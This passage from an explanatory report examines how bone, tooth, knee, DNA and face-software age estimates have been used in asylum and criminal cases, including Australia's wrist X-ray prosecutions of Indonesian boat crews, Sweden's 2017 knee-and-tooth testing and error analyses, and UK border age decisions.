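|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 26% | 1% |
| 20 | 17% | 50% | 6% |
| 23 | 3% | 83% | 26% |
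| 25 | 0.5% | 94% | 50% |

A real program would do worse on poor photographs, because very large errors, like those Cognitec's software made on NIST's border photographs, are more common than a bell curve predicts. Lighthouse Reports found that a higher challenge age reduces errors with minors overall but widens the relative gap between groups. In the leaked report, the Home Office acknowledges that a higher threshold protects more children "at the expense of" classing more adults as children.

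British shops were using a challenge age of 25 for alcohol long before age-estimation software, with staff asking anyone who looks younger for identification. By the figures in the table, a shop that used this program would ask 94% of 20-year-old customers for identification. That rate is acceptable because the estimate only decides whom to ask, and a driving licence then settles the customer's age. A 20-year-old without his licence can't buy a drink, but the error doesn't lead to an adult being housed with children, as it could in an asylum case.

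An officer at the border wants an age estimate because the person has no licence to show. If the officer treats everyone with an estimated age below 25 as a child, nearly all 20-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds go into children's accommodation. If the officer lowers the cut-off to 20 to avoid this, about one in six of those who have just turned 17 goes to an adult centre. The shop's margin does little harm only because a reliable check follows it, so a government can't expect the same result from using the same cut-off of 25.

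A challenge age could still help decide who needs a fuller assessment, as long as an estimate above it is not final either. The Home Office describes its plan in roughly this way, with the software giving officers additional information. But fuller assessments take up social workers' time, and a cut-off of 25 would require one for almost every young adult who arrives without papers.

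## How is estimated age used in criminal cases?

A criminal court has to settle a defendant's age before it passes sentence, whereas an immigration officer who doubts an age estimate can send the person for a fuller assessment and decide later. The court also needs the defendant's age on the day of the offence, which may be months or years before anyone examined him. If the evidence leaves doubt, the outcome depends on which side had to prove his age and to what standard.

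### Who proves age, and for which day

Suppose an X-ray of a young man arrested for a stabbing is equally consistent with his being 17 or 19. The court will treat him as a minor if the prosecution has to prove that he was an adult, and as an adult if he has to prove that he was a minor.

Australia's mandatory prison terms for people smuggling do not apply to someone who was under 18 at the time, but in 2012 the Migration Act did not say which side had to prove the defendant's age. According to *The use of wrist x-ray analysis*, a chapter of the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2012 inquiry into these cases, most courts put the burden on the prosecution, some on the defendant and others on neither. By 2012 prosecutors had accepted the burden, but Legal Aid Queensland told the inquiry that there had been an "informal reversal", because prosecutors charged young people as adults and left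 the defence to gather proof that they were children.

The standard of proof was also lower for age than for guilt. The prosecution had to prove people smuggling beyond reasonable doubt, but had to prove only on the balance of probabilities that the defendant was an adult. A court that was 51% sure could therefore class a defendant as an adult, who would face at least five years in prison if convicted.

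Ministers and officials said they gave young people the benefit of the doubt, but the commission found that police and prosecutors often asked only whether they believed someone was a minor or an adult. In those cases they did not allow for being unable to tell, which is when the benefit of the doubt is meant to apply.

The relevant date is clearer. The Australian law refers to the defendant's age when the offence was committed, and India's Supreme Court adopted the same date in *Pratap Singh v. State of Jharkhand*, as *Retrospective X-ray Assessment of Wrist Joint Ossification Centers for Age Estimation*, an Indian study, explains. A doctor's estimate describes the day of the examination, so someone has to subtract the time in between:

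age at the offence = age at the examination − time since the offence

Suppose the suspect's bones and teeth give the same results as those of the young Somali man described earlier, with a minimum age of 17.3, a most likely age of 19.5 and a maximum of 22.3. If the doctor examined him 18 months after the stabbing, he was at least 15.8 when it happened, most likely 18.0 and at most 20.8. Subtracting the 18 months does not narrow the five-year range. Forgetting to subtract them does the most harm when the minimum age is just over a threshold. A defendant with a minimum age of 18.6 at the examination is an adult by then, but he could have been 17.1 at the time of the crime.

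### Wrist X-rays and the Indonesian boat crews

Between 2008 and 2011, hundreds of Indonesians arrived in Australia as crew on boats carrying asylum seekers. Many of the youngest came from poor fishing villages, and recruiters had often lured them aboard without telling them what the voyage was for. *People smugglers, statistics and bone age* (Cole, 2012) describes a typical case. The navy intercepted a boat carrying four crew and about eighty Afghans. One of the crew gave a date of birth that made him 17, and 15 months later a court held a hearing to decide his age.

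That hearing mattered a great deal because government policy was to send minors home unless the circumstances were exceptional. An adult convicted of the usual charge faced at least five years in prison and could not apply for parole for the first three.

Since 2001, regulations had named wrist X-rays as an official way of determining age. Police arranged an X-ray, usually of the left wrist, and a radiologist compared it with the Greulich and Pyle atlas, the American collection of hand X-rays from the 1930s. If the result was 19 or over, police asked a second radiologist to report the probability that the person was under 18.

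Greulich and Pyle had compiled their atlas for a different purpose, to help doctors judge whether a child of known age was developing early or late. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Biomedical markers and the assessment of chronological age*, another chapter of the inquiry, notes their warning that people tended to expect more precision from such methods than the designers intended. The atlas's last picture for boys, labelled 19 years, shows a fully developed wrist, so it is the best match for a man of 25 or 60, and also for a boy whose wrist finished developing early.

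### How a finished wrist became a 78% chance of being an adult

Prosecutors relied mainly on one radiologist, who turned this picture into a probability. He assumed that 19 was the average age at which the wrist finishes developing. From a table in the atlas, he took a standard deviation of 15.4 months for boys of 17, then assumed that ages follow a bell curve. The age of 18 is one year below his average, which in standard deviations is:

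(18 − 19) ÷ (15.4 ÷ 12) = −0.78

About 22% of a bell curve lies below that point. In his reports, he gave the figure as 21.79% and concluded that someone whose wrist had finished developing had a 78% chance of being an adult. The court only had to find that the person was more likely than not an adult, so 78% seemed more than enough, and prosecutors won several cases using it.

Neither the average nor the standard deviation was right for this calculation. The atlas shows a finished wrist at 19 because most boys have one by that age, but it does not give the average age at which they reach that stage. The standard deviation of 15.4 months measures variation among 17-year-olds whose wrists were still developing. James Christie, a radiologist at a Sydney children's hospital, told the inquiry that the method would give a boy of 17 and a man of 60 the same probability of being under 18, because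 both match the picture labelled 19.

The atlas alone could not have given the court the probability it wanted. That probability also depends on the share of minors among the crew members whom police X-rayed (the base rate), and the atlas has no data on Indonesian boat crews.

Tim Cole, a medical statistician in London, estimated the average age at which boys' wrists finish developing. According to a manual for the Tanner-Whitehouse method, 3% of boys have a fully developed wrist at 15.1 years, 10% at 15.8 and 25% at 16.7. Cole fitted a bell curve to these figures and got an average of 17.6 years, with a standard deviation of 16.5 months. By this estimate, 61% of boys have a fully developed wrist before they turn 18.

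His curve is an extrapolation, because all three points describe the earliest quarter of boys. He acknowledges that the atlas's pictures suggest a later average, between 18 and 19. But a later average wouldn't change the conclusion much. If it were 18.5 with the same spread, 36% of boys would still have a finished wrist before 18.

The 61% is the share of boys whose wrists finish maturing before 18, not the probability that a defendant with a mature wrist is a minor. Cole therefore also calculated a likelihood ratio. About 84% of 19-year-olds and 33% of 17-year-olds have a mature wrist, so a mature wrist is about 2.6 times as likely at 19 as at 17. He notes that doctors usually regard a ratio below 5 to 10 as uninformative. With the later average maturation age of 18.5, the ratio would be 4.7, which is still weak. A mature wrist is much stronger evidence against a claim to be 15, with a ratio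 of about 30.

Delay weakens the evidence further. Suppose the court has to decide whether the defendant was 17 or 19 at the time of the offence, and police X-ray him a year later, when he is 18 or 20. By Cole's curve, 61% of 18-year-olds and 96% of 20-year-olds have a finished wrist, so a finished wrist is about 1.6 times as likely at the older age, down from 2.6 times without the delay.

An X-ray showing a wrist that is still growing is more useful, because by the same curve this is about four times as common at 17 as at 19. Two legal aid bodies asked the inquiry not to rule out wrist X-rays, because such results had got some boys home quickly. The commission agreed that the government should keep dropping cases when an X-ray showed that the wrist was still growing, subject to ethical concerns about radiation.

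### What the 2012 inquiry found

The Australian Human Rights Commission examined the records of 180 crew members who said they were children and who arrived between September 2008 and November 2011. Police had X-rayed 118 of them.

| Outcome at the time of the inquiry | X-rayed | Not X-rayed |
|---|---|---|
| Sent home without charge | 33 | 51 |
| Charged, then prosecution dropped | 48 | 7 |
| Charged and convicted | 29 | 2 |
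| Charged and found not guilty | 6 | 0 |
| Case still before the courts | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 118 | 62 |

Prosecutors charged 72% of those who had an X-ray and 18% of those who did not. Part of the gap may be because police were less likely to X-ray boys who were obviously young. Prosecutors later dropped more than half of their cases against the X-rayed group, mostly because they doubted they could prove the defendant was an adult.

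The Australian Human Rights Commission's *An age of uncertainty* (2012), the inquiry's full report, found that X-rayed crew members whose prosecutions ended in this way had spent an average of 14.4 months in custody, including 6.6 months in adult prisons. Even those whom prosecutors never charged spent an average of 5.4 months in detention.

The X-ray could also make a defendant look dishonest. In one case, a police officer wanted the facts presented at sentencing to mention that the defendant had "misled us" by saying he was a juvenile. The officer's only stated reason for disbelieving him was the result of what he called a costly and time-consuming procedure. If that result was wrong, the court would have been told that a child had lied about his age when he had told the truth.

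Four medical bodies, including the national college of radiologists, had said the technique was unreliable. The commission found that prosecutors had failed to recognize their duty to disclose to the defence material they held that undermined their expert's evidence. It attributed some of the failures to heavy workloads and others to political and public pressure to be tough on people smuggling.

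Some courts had already rejected the evidence. In 2011, a Western Australian judge was not persuaded that a crew member known as RMA was 18 or over, and sent his case to the Children's Court. Prosecutors then dropped the charges and he went home to Indonesia. The case database of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime lists his age as 14. Defence lawyers in 11 other cases asked Cole for a report on the radiologist's statistics, and prosecutors dropped nine of those cases.

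In late 2011, the authorities stopped relying on wrist X-rays unless they had other evidence of age. They also began interviewing crew members about their age and looking harder for documents in Indonesia. In 2012, the attorney-general's department reviewed 28 convictions and released 15 people because of reasonable doubt that they had been adults when they were caught. They had spent an average of 31.6 months in detention, all but about three of those months in adult prisons. The review also concluded that eight of the 28 probably had been adults, so officials were right to suspect that some crew members gave a false age, but they could not identify them from the X-rays.

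### Quashed convictions and compensation

Release did not overturn anyone's conviction. Ali Jasmin, also known as Ali Yasmin, was tried as a 19-year-old because the charge sheet gave his date of birth as 12 October 1990. In 2017, Western Australia's Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. The broadcaster SBS reported that two of the judges said it had been "unsafe" to conclude that he was 18. The court acquitted him instead of ordering a new trial. The same court later overturned the convictions of six others, according to The Qldr's *Indonesian teen smugglers’ names cleared*. All six had received the minimum adult sentence of five years.

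Two more Indonesians, Anto and Samsul Bahar, were still waiting to clear their names in 2026. Both were 15 when Australian police classed them as adults. They had already used up their appeals on other grounds, so they needed the federal attorney-general to send their cases back to court. An earlier attorney-general refused, even though a court had by then accepted in a separate case that wrist X-rays had caused a miscarriage of justice. Knaus (2026) reported in February, in *Indonesians wrongly deemed adult people smugglers by Australian police finally cleared*, that the attorney-general's successor, Michelle Rowland, had agreed to a fresh appeal. Their solicitor said it had taken six years to get that far, and that other former crew members also wanted to clear their names.

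Yasmin also led a class action against the Australian government, which agreed to pay A$27.5 million without admitting liability. A Federal Court judge approved the settlement in December 2023 (Horan, 2023, *Yasmin v Commonwealth of Australia*). The claim covered children who arrived between 2007 and 2013, and the lawyers had to find them in remote coastal communities more than a decade later.

By July 2026, 373 people had registered and the administrator had assessed 223 as entitled to compensation, according to *Yasmin v Commonwealth of Australia (No 4)* (Horan, 2026). He had turned down 163 people, either because they did not qualify or because he did not have enough information to establish their identity and eligibility. Fifty-five people had asked for a review. About A$17 million remained to be paid, or roughly A$76,000 for each entitled person if no review succeeded, on top of some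 earlier payments. Running the scheme had cost A$6.3 million. The government had agreed to pay up to A$2.5 million of that, so most of the cost came out of the children's compensation. The court did not plan to hear the application for final payments before 30 November 2026.

### Bones and teeth as evidence in India and Türkiye

Indian courts often have to decide a defendant's age without a reliable birth certificate, and bone X-rays are common evidence. In *Jarnail Singh v. State of Haryana*, the Supreme Court said courts should look first for a school record, then for a birth certificate from a local authority, and use a medical test only if they have neither. If Australia had followed this order, police would have had to look for papers in Indonesia before relying on an X-ray.

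In Türkiye, forensic doctors estimate age for courts that must decide whether a child is above or below 12 or 15. X-rays are more informative at those ages than at 18, because more bones and teeth are still developing. They still lead to some children being wrongly placed above the threshold and others below it, as the study of 1,384 Turkish children showed.

That study also illustrates how far automated methods are from replacing the doctor. Two forensic doctors examined every tooth on the X-rays and agreed on its stage of development. Doğan and colleagues gave their computer models only these stages, not the X-rays, to convert into an age. If the doctors misread a tooth, the model would start from the wrong stage. At least one member of the team works for the justice ministry's Council of Forensic Medicine, so Turkish forensic doctors are already testing such models, but on old X-rays from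 a dental clinic rather than on defendants.

Automated age estimation still appears to be used only in research in both countries. Developers designed the Indian face program described earlier to find false ages in the national identity system, not for criminal trials. Hospitals in several countries use BoneXpert, a commercial program that reads hand X-rays, but Bianchi and colleagues found that forensic validation of such systems was still limited. Only three of the 23 studies in their review tested artificial intelligence.

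A radiologist who uses software that estimates age at work might also use it to prepare a court report. If the report gives only the final age, the judge and the defence may not know that software helped produce it. Courts could avoid this by requiring experts to name any program they used and give its estimate separately from their own.

### What a court would need before admitting a software estimate

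The Australian radiologist's calculation was simple enough for a statistician to critique in a few pages. Nobody can check a neural network's estimate in the same way, so a court would have to rely on how accurately the program had estimated other people's ages.

The expert should report the share of minors the program classes as adults, measured on people close to the legal threshold, and the number of people in the test. The test should use the same decision rule as the case, including any safety margin. Doğan and colleagues also recommend reporting likelihood ratios at the threshold and separate results for each age group, to show whether the program overestimates the ages of younger people. A mean absolute error is not enough, and neither is a test with as few minors as the collarbone program's, which included 38.

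The people a method was tested on also need to resemble the defendant. Doğan and colleagues used only high-quality X-rays of healthy children and excluded those with severe decay or certain missing teeth, so their error rates may not apply to a boy who has never seen a dentist. Sharing a nationality isn't enough. The Australian inquiry found only one study of bone development in Indonesians, and its subjects were schoolchildren in and around Jakarta who were having orthodontic treatment. Boys from remote fishing villages may have grown up with poorer food and more illness than those children.

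Australia failed to meet even the easiest of these requirements, disclosure to the defence. For a software estimate, prosecutors should hand over the original image, the name and version of the program, the full result with its prediction interval, and any tests or expert opinions that cast doubt on it. They should also hand over results from other images or programs, because an expert who tried three photographs could otherwise report only the one that made the defendant look oldest. A company may refuse to reveal its code to protect its business, but the defence could still learn a good deal if its own expert could run the program on several hundred images of people of known age.

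German forensic guidelines already required much of this from human experts in 2000. A report had to name the studies behind the estimate, give the most probable age with its range, and discuss how the person's origin, living conditions and health might affect the result. In 2011, Australia's government announced a new procedure that it said followed these guidelines, but the commission found that none of the expert reports in the people-smuggling cases complied with them. Courts would have to exclude reports that omit this information, since the guidelines alone did not change what experts wrote.

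A court could also admit an estimate for one purpose and not another. Victoria Legal Aid proposed that wrist X-rays could support a claim to be a child but should never prove adulthood on their own. The same rule would suit software whose errors near 18 are still poorly known. Some adults would pass as minors, but no child would go to an adult prison solely because of an untested program.

### Estimating the age of someone nobody can examine

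When police have only a bloodstain, they can estimate the age of the person who left it from DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change with age. At certain places on the DNA, the share of copies with a mark rises or falls fairly steadily over a lifetime. A laboratory measures this share at several places, and a formula based on people of known age converts the results into an estimate. VISAGE, a European research consortium, reported in 2021 that its estimates were off by an average of 3.2 years for blood and 3.7 for cells from inside the cheek. If the errors for blood follow a bell curve, an estimate of 30 means that the person is probably between 22 and 38. German law has allowed police to estimate age from crime-scene DNA since 2019. The estimate can help them decide whom to look for first, but it doesn't prove who left the blood. Once they have a suspect, an ordinary DNA profile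 can show whether the blood is his. An average error of about three years is also too large to settle whether a suspect was 17 or 18.

Investigators who seize sexual abuse images may need to know whether an unidentified person in them is a child. Face software can help them sort a large collection and find the youngest victims sooner. On NIST's border photographs, the MAE of leading programs for teenage girls was between 2.1 and 5.0 years, and errors may be larger on seized images, where the face may be turned away or partly hidden. An estimate can therefore be a lead, but it can't prove that someone who looks about 18 was under 18. The strongest proof comes from identifying the victim, finding her date of birth and establishing when the picture was taken. The error that endangers the defendant is also reversed here, because he could go to prison if the software classes an adult in a picture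 as a minor. A cautious expert would have to report the highest age compatible with the image, whereas the minimum-age concept relies on the lowest. Some laws cover people who merely appear to be children, and in those cases the court has to judge how old the person looks.

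## What did Sweden's mass testing with knee scans and dental X-rays show?

In 2017, Sweden's National Board of Forensic Medicine (Rättsmedicinalverket) tested 9,617 asylum seekers to judge whether they were over 18, using an MRI scan of the knee and an X-ray of the wisdom teeth. Nobody had tried this combination on people of known age, so its error rates were unknown. Two researchers later used the results to estimate them, and their best estimate was that the procedure had classed about a third of the minors as adults.

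### How the testing began

In the autumn of 2015, about 35,000 people applied for asylum in Sweden as unaccompanied children. Many had no reliable identity papers, and the Migration Agency was not ordering any medical age assessments. In May 2016, the government told the National Board of Forensic Medicine to start them "with great haste", according to *Granskning av Rättsmedicinalverkets metod för medicinsk åldersbedömning i asylprocessen* (2021), the report of a later government inquiry, Utredningen om medicinsk åldersbedömning. Testing began in March 2017.

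Two radiologists, working separately, judged whether the growth plate at the lower end of the thigh bone had closed. Two dentists judged whether a lower wisdom tooth had reached stage H, with fully closed roots. The knee or tooth counted as mature only if both readers said it was. For males, the board reported that the person was more likely to be 18 or over if either the knee or a wisdom tooth was mature.

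Requiring two readers to agree protects minors, but accepting either a mature knee or mature teeth as evidence of adulthood puts them at greater risk, because a boy who develops early in only one is classed as an adult. Rättsmedicinalverket's *Medical age assessment* estimates that about 9% of boys aged 15 to 18 have at least one of the two, and only 0.4% have both. Requiring both would have nearly eliminated the more dangerous error, classing minors as adults, but it would have classed about 72% of men aged 18 to 21 as minors, instead of 22%. The government had asked Rättsmedicinalverket to avoid both errors.

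Rättsmedicinalverket's *Exempel på rättsmedicinskt utlåtande om ålder*, a sample of the statement sent to the Migration Agency, warns that the procedure could misjudge about 10% of minors close to 18. In September 2017, the forensic doctor Fredrik Tamsen objected that if each examination was wrong for 10% of minors, accepting either one would be wrong for nearly twice as many:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

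VoF's *Åldersbestämningar en statistisk utmaning* (2018) points out that a single figure for all minors also hides the higher risk near 18. The board later estimated the risk at 10% for boys aged 15 to 18 and 20% for boys of 17. The warning therefore understated the risk by about half for the boys it described.

### Why the results were surprising

The table shows the 2017 results for males from *Error rates for unvalidated medical age assessment procedures* (Mostad and Tamsen, 2018). The paper's text gives the number of males as 9,617, but the males in the table add up to 9,280, and 9,617 is the total when the 337 females are included.

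| | Knee mature | Knee immature | Knee unreadable or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom teeth mature | 4,176 | 348 | 187 |
| Wisdom teeth immature | 1,735 | 1,087 | 83 |
| Wisdom teeth unreadable or missing | 1,364 | 237 | 63 |

The rule classed 7,810 of these males, or 84%, as adults. The board had said that knees generally mature later than teeth, so observers were surprised that a mature knee with immature teeth was five times as common as the reverse. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined 203 cases and found that at least 98 included a statement that this growth plate matures between the ages of 22 and 28 in most people, according to *Sammanställning av kritiken mot medicinska åldersbedömningar år 2017 och framåt* (2019), a timeline by the children's asylum law centre Barnens Asylrättscentrum.

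If knees and teeth matured at the same ages, the two mismatched groups would be about equal in size, however old the people were. But more people had a mature knee with immature teeth than the reverse, which shows that the knees matured earlier, at least as the board's radiologists read them. The counts can't show whether the knees really were mature or the radiologists were too quick to call them so. Either way, the result was the same for a 17-year-old whose knee was read as mature.

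### Estimating errors without knowing anyone's age

Petter Mostad, a statistician, and Tamsen, who had previously worked for the board, asked which combinations of ages and maturation rates could have produced this table. They described the maturation of each body part with a curve:

share mature at a given age = Φ((age − m) ÷ s)

Here m is the age at which half of males are mature, s measures how much that age varies between people, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below the given point. Published studies suggested an m of about 18.5 years for knees and 19.5 for wisdom teeth. Estimates varied between studies, from 18.6 to 20.9 for teeth, so the model allowed each value to be about 1.6 years higher or lower.

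The researchers also had to start with an assumption about the ages of the people tested. They assumed ages from 15 to 30, with about 35% under 18, but allowed the model's estimates to differ greatly from this.

Each choice of curves and ages predicts a table of results. Suppose 73% of 19-year-olds have a mature knee and 40% have mature wisdom teeth. If the two mature independently, 44% (73% × 60%) have a mature knee and immature teeth, and 11% (27% × 40%) have an immature knee and mature teeth. Adding up such figures for every age gives the full table, which can be compared with the real one. A computer worked through a million steps, favouring combinations that fitted both the board's counts and the published studies. The researchers then averaged the results.

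| | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Minors among the males tested | 15% | 1% to 34% |
| Minors classed as adults | 33% | 6% to 61% |
| Adults classed as minors | 7% | 2% to 14% |

The procedure classed about 550 minors as adults, but estimates range from 16 to 1,902. The model's average estimate of the total number of minors is 1,380, and 550 is 40% of that, not 33%. The percentages differ because the error rate tends to be higher in scenarios with more minors, and those scenarios count for more when the numbers are averaged.

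The ranges are wide because the counts alone cannot establish anyone's actual age. If everyone tested had been a year younger, and knees and teeth had matured a year earlier, the table would have been identical. Only the published studies tie the estimates to real ages. The order of maturation is much more certain. Knees matured roughly 1 to 1.5 years before teeth under every set of starting assumptions that Mostad and Tamsen tried.

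The researchers also assumed that knees and wisdom teeth mature independently in people of the same age, but no study had checked this. They did not adjust for differences in ancestry or living conditions between the asylum seekers and the people in the published studies.

Most of the minors classed as adults were probably males whose knee and teeth results disagreed. By these estimates, about 1% of males with a mature knee and mature teeth were minors, compared with 19% of those with a mature knee and immature teeth and 24% of those with an immature knee and mature teeth. The two mismatched groups contained 2,083 people, of whom about 410 were minors, three-quarters of all the minors classed as adults. Classing both groups as minors would have corrected those 410 errors but created about 1,670 new ones, or about four adults classed as minors for each minor protected. Anyone who thinks that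 classing a minor as an adult is more than four times as bad as the opposite error would find the board's rule hard to defend.

### The second opinions and the board's reply

Some asylum seekers or their supporters sent the knee scans to the German scientists whose research was the main basis for the board's method. By the time Mostad and Tamsen wrote their paper, the scientists had reviewed 137 knees that the board had judged mature and judged 75 of them (55%) immature.

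People arranged these 137 reviews privately, and they had most reason to do so when a result seemed wrong. The cases were therefore not a random sample, and the board's error rate across all cases could be much lower than 55%. But the disagreement came from the people who had developed the method, which was a good reason to check more cases.

The board ran its own check by having two of its expert radiologists reread a random sample of knee scans previously judged mature, without knowing the earlier result. Rättsmedicinalverket's *Kvalitetsgranskning av knäbedömningar i medicinska åldersbedömningsärenden* (2018) reports that both experts judged the knee mature in 187 of 209 cases (89.5%). They also both judged the knee mature in seven of another ten cases, where the original readers had disagreed and the board had counted the knee as immature.

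Because the sample was random, this is better evidence of how consistently the board's radiologists read scans than the second opinions are. It doesn't show that they read them correctly, because all four could have used the same overly loose standard for calling a knee mature. Sending the same 209 scans to the German scientists would have tested that.

In October 2018, the board replied to its critics that it did not matter if knees matured earlier than previously thought. It argued that only maturity relative to the age of 18 counted, and that a closed growth plate was still unusual in people under that age. The first point is right, since the order in which knees and teeth mature doesn't itself cause errors, but that order is evidence about how many minors have mature knees. If half of males have a mature knee by about 18, as Mostad and Tamsen estimate, many 17-year-olds must have one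 too.

### A different rule for females, and an independent review

The board had already changed its rule for females in March 2018, after a German study found mature knees in most girls of 16 and 17. From then on, it classed a female as an adult only if both her knee and her wisdom teeth were mature. If only one was mature, it reported that the results did not allow an assessment. A girl with a mature knee and immature teeth could therefore get a different result after the change than before it.

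The table shows the board's own estimates of its errors, as given in the inquiry's 2021 report, which considered them uncertain.

| | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Minors aged 15 to 18 classed as adults | 10% | 3% |
| 17-year-olds classed as adults | 20% | 6% |
| Adults aged 18 to 21 classed as minors | 22% | 76% |

In December 2018, the Swedish Society of Medicine and the national council on medical ethics called for an independent review. The government appointed the inquiry in June 2020. At the inquiry's request, a state agency that evaluates medical evidence reviewed the research and judged it insufficient for both the knee and the wisdom teeth. The inquiry said that a method should class fewer minors as adults than adults as minors, but it did not reject the board's method or say what level of error was acceptable. It also concluded that the board should have published a full account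 of its evidence, assumptions and margins of error before it started testing.

Mostad and Tamsen wanted the board to test the whole procedure, with the same readers, on volunteers of known age. If the error rate for 17-year-old boys were 20%, testing 300 of them would have been enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points. The board examined more than 300 asylum seekers in an average fortnight of 2017, so a proper test would have been small compared with the programme.

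### The 2024 probability model

Heldring, Rezaie and colleagues (2024), in *A probability model for estimating age in young individuals*, developed a replacement model that gives the probability that someone is under 15, 18 or 21. Several team members work for the board. The model can use a hand X-ray, a CT scan of the collarbone or an MRI scan of the knee, alone or with an X-ray of the wisdom teeth.

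It first estimates how common each stage of development is at each age, then uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each age given the stage. This order reduces age mimicry. Where a study had published only summaries, the team simulated 10,000 possible sets of individual ages. To combine a bone with the wisdom teeth, the model assumes that the bone and the teeth develop independently, as Mostad and Tamsen's model did. It does not combine two bones, because their development is linked.

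The model also assumes that every age within a chosen range is equally likely. For the knee, that range is 15 to 21, which implies that half of those tested are minors. If only 15% are minors, as Mostad and Tamsen estimated for 2017, this assumption makes the model err towards classing people as minors. In a group made up mostly of minors, it would make the model err towards classing people as adults.

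The team tested the model on people of known age and classified someone as an adult only if the probability of being under 18 was below 35%. The table shows the errors at 18, calculated from the results in the board's method description (Rättsmedicinalverket, 2024).

| Body part | People tested | Boys classed as adults | Girls classed as adults | Men classed as minors | Women classed as minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
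| Wisdom teeth | 2,984 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Hand and wrist | 687 | 1% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| Knee | 434 | 4% | 22% | 18% | 9% |
| Collarbone | 450 | 18% | 18% | 24% | 14% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The samples for teeth and hands included children as young as 7, whereas most people in the collarbone sample were at least 17, which makes the collarbone look worse. The knee scans came from a Swedish study that, as Mostad and Tamsen noted, included no boys between 17 and a half and 18, the same gap as in Dallora and colleagues' sample.

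The table does not include knee and wisdom teeth, the combination Sweden uses for asylum seekers. The team tested only one combination, hand and wisdom teeth, at the threshold of 15. The board argues that combining body parts makes the model more precise, and that it therefore works better in practice than the tests suggest. This is plausible, but it still needs to be tested on people close to 18.

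### What Sweden does in 2026

Sweden still uses knee scans and dental X-rays, but only after other steps. According to Sweden's official answer in the European Migration Network's *Member States' practices regarding age assessment of third country nationals* (2026), the Migration Agency first interviews the applicant and asks local social services for their observations. If the applicant has still not shown that he or she is probably under 18, the agency can request a medical assessment, and it weighs the result with the other evidence.

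Few people now reach that stage. Rättsmedicinalverket's *Årsredovisning 2025*, the board's annual report, records 161 asylum assessments in 2023, 69 in 2024 and 30 in 2025, and attributes the fall to the declining number of asylum seekers. The new model therefore arrived after the vast majority of Sweden's tests.

The EU's new asylum rules, which apply from June 2026, allow medical examinations only as a last resort, but they extend age assessment to children who arrive with their parents. Rättsmedicinalverket, Sweden's forensic medicine board, said in its *Yttrande över promemorian Migrations- och asylpakten* (2025) that it could not tell whether its caseload would rise or fall. The Migration Agency expected fewer orders in the second half of 2026, but the board thought that forecast covered only unaccompanied children.

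The board also assesses suspects in criminal cases, though only three in 2025. Its published model covers the thresholds of 15, 18 and 21, but not Sweden's new threshold of 14 for serious offences. The same age curves could give a probability of being under 14, but the published tests don't show how accurate that probability would be.

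## How does the UK plan to use face estimates at the border, and would officers catch the errors?

The UK plans to use face estimates at the start of an age assessment, when immigration officers first meet someone and decide whether to treat that person as a child, whereas Sweden orders scans only late in the process. Officers already make this decision by eye and make many mistakes, so even an inaccurate program might help them. Whether it does depends largely on what they do when the program is wrong.

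### The initial age decision

Officers accept many claimed ages without question. If they doubt a claim and there are no reliable documents, they make an initial age decision. The Home Office's staff guidance, *Assessing age* (2025), sets out three possible outcomes.

1. **Adult.** Two members of staff, at least one of them a chief immigration officer or of equivalent grade, independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly" suggest someone significantly over 18, and there is little or no evidence for the claimed age. Officers also treat people as adults if documents prove it or if they sign a form admitting it.
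2. **Child.** The officers accept the claimed age after all.
3. **Child for now.** The officers can't be sure, so they treat the person as a child until someone looks into it further. If she is alone, she goes into the care of a local authority.

Social workers then take over. A full assessment by a local authority takes up to six to eight weeks on average. It must follow rules developed from a 2003 court case involving the London borough of Merton. The National Age Assessment Board, a team of social workers inside the Home Office, does some of the assessments. Both local authorities and the board decide a person's age on the balance of probabilities.

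Suppose the young woman who arrived by boat says she is 17. She goes to an adult centre if both officers are convinced that she is in her mid-twenties, but she should go to the local authority if either thinks she might be 19. No specific age defines "significantly over 18", so two officers who agree that she looks 21 could disagree about whether that is enough. Between 2019 and 2021 the Home Office used a threshold of 25, which the Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity, wants it to bring back.

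The table shows the outcomes of initial age decisions from July 2025 to March 2026, from the Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026).

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, judged significantly over 18 | 1,905 | 44% |
| Adult by own admission | 274 | 6% |
| Child | 1,363 | 32% |
| Treated as a child until further assessment | 767 | 18% |

Officers judged 1,905 people to be clearly adult, about two and a half times as many as they sent for further assessment. If the test works as written, very few of those people should be minors.

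### How often are the officers wrong?

In the second half of 2025, officials classed 1,885 people as adults at their first assessment, usually an initial age decision. By April 2026, 949 of them had gone on to another assessment. Social workers had found that 326 were children, and 377 were still waiting for a decision. The other 246 had apparently been confirmed as adults.

Those 326 people are 17% of everyone first classed as an adult, but 57% of those whose second assessment had produced a decision. Neither figure is the officers' true error rate. Using 17% means assuming that everyone who is still waiting, or who never had a second assessment, is an adult. The 57% excludes those people, who may be very different from the people social workers have seen.

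People get a second assessment because they approach a local authority, or because a lawyer, charity or accommodation provider refers them. A 17-year-old in an adult hotel has a strong reason to seek one, and a 27-year-old who lied has less reason. Suppose officers class 1,000 people as adults and 200 of them are really children. If 80% of the children and 10% of the adults ask for another assessment, social workers would see 160 children and 80 adults. They would overturn two-thirds of the decisions they reviewed, even though only a fifth of all the decisions were wrong.

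GMIAU, an immigration advice charity in Manchester, makes this mistake when it concludes that well over half of the decisions are wrong because social workers overturn more than half of those they review. The same caution applies to a larger set of figures the Helen Bamber Foundation collected from local authorities. EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics* reports that in 2025 social workers completed assessments of 1,454 young people whom officials had placed in adult accommodation or detention, and found that 755 (52%) were children.

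David Bolt, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, sampled 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. According to *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026), local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 (76%) were children. That percentage is based on very few cases, and only on those that reached a local authority.

The selection can also hide mistakes, because a child may not know that he can ask for another assessment, or the government may remove him from the country before he gets one. Social workers also make errors, so some of the 326 may be adults. Still, the 17% will almost certainly rise as social workers decide the pending cases. If those cases turn out like the ones already decided, the number found to be children will reach about 540, or 29% of everyone first classed as an adult.

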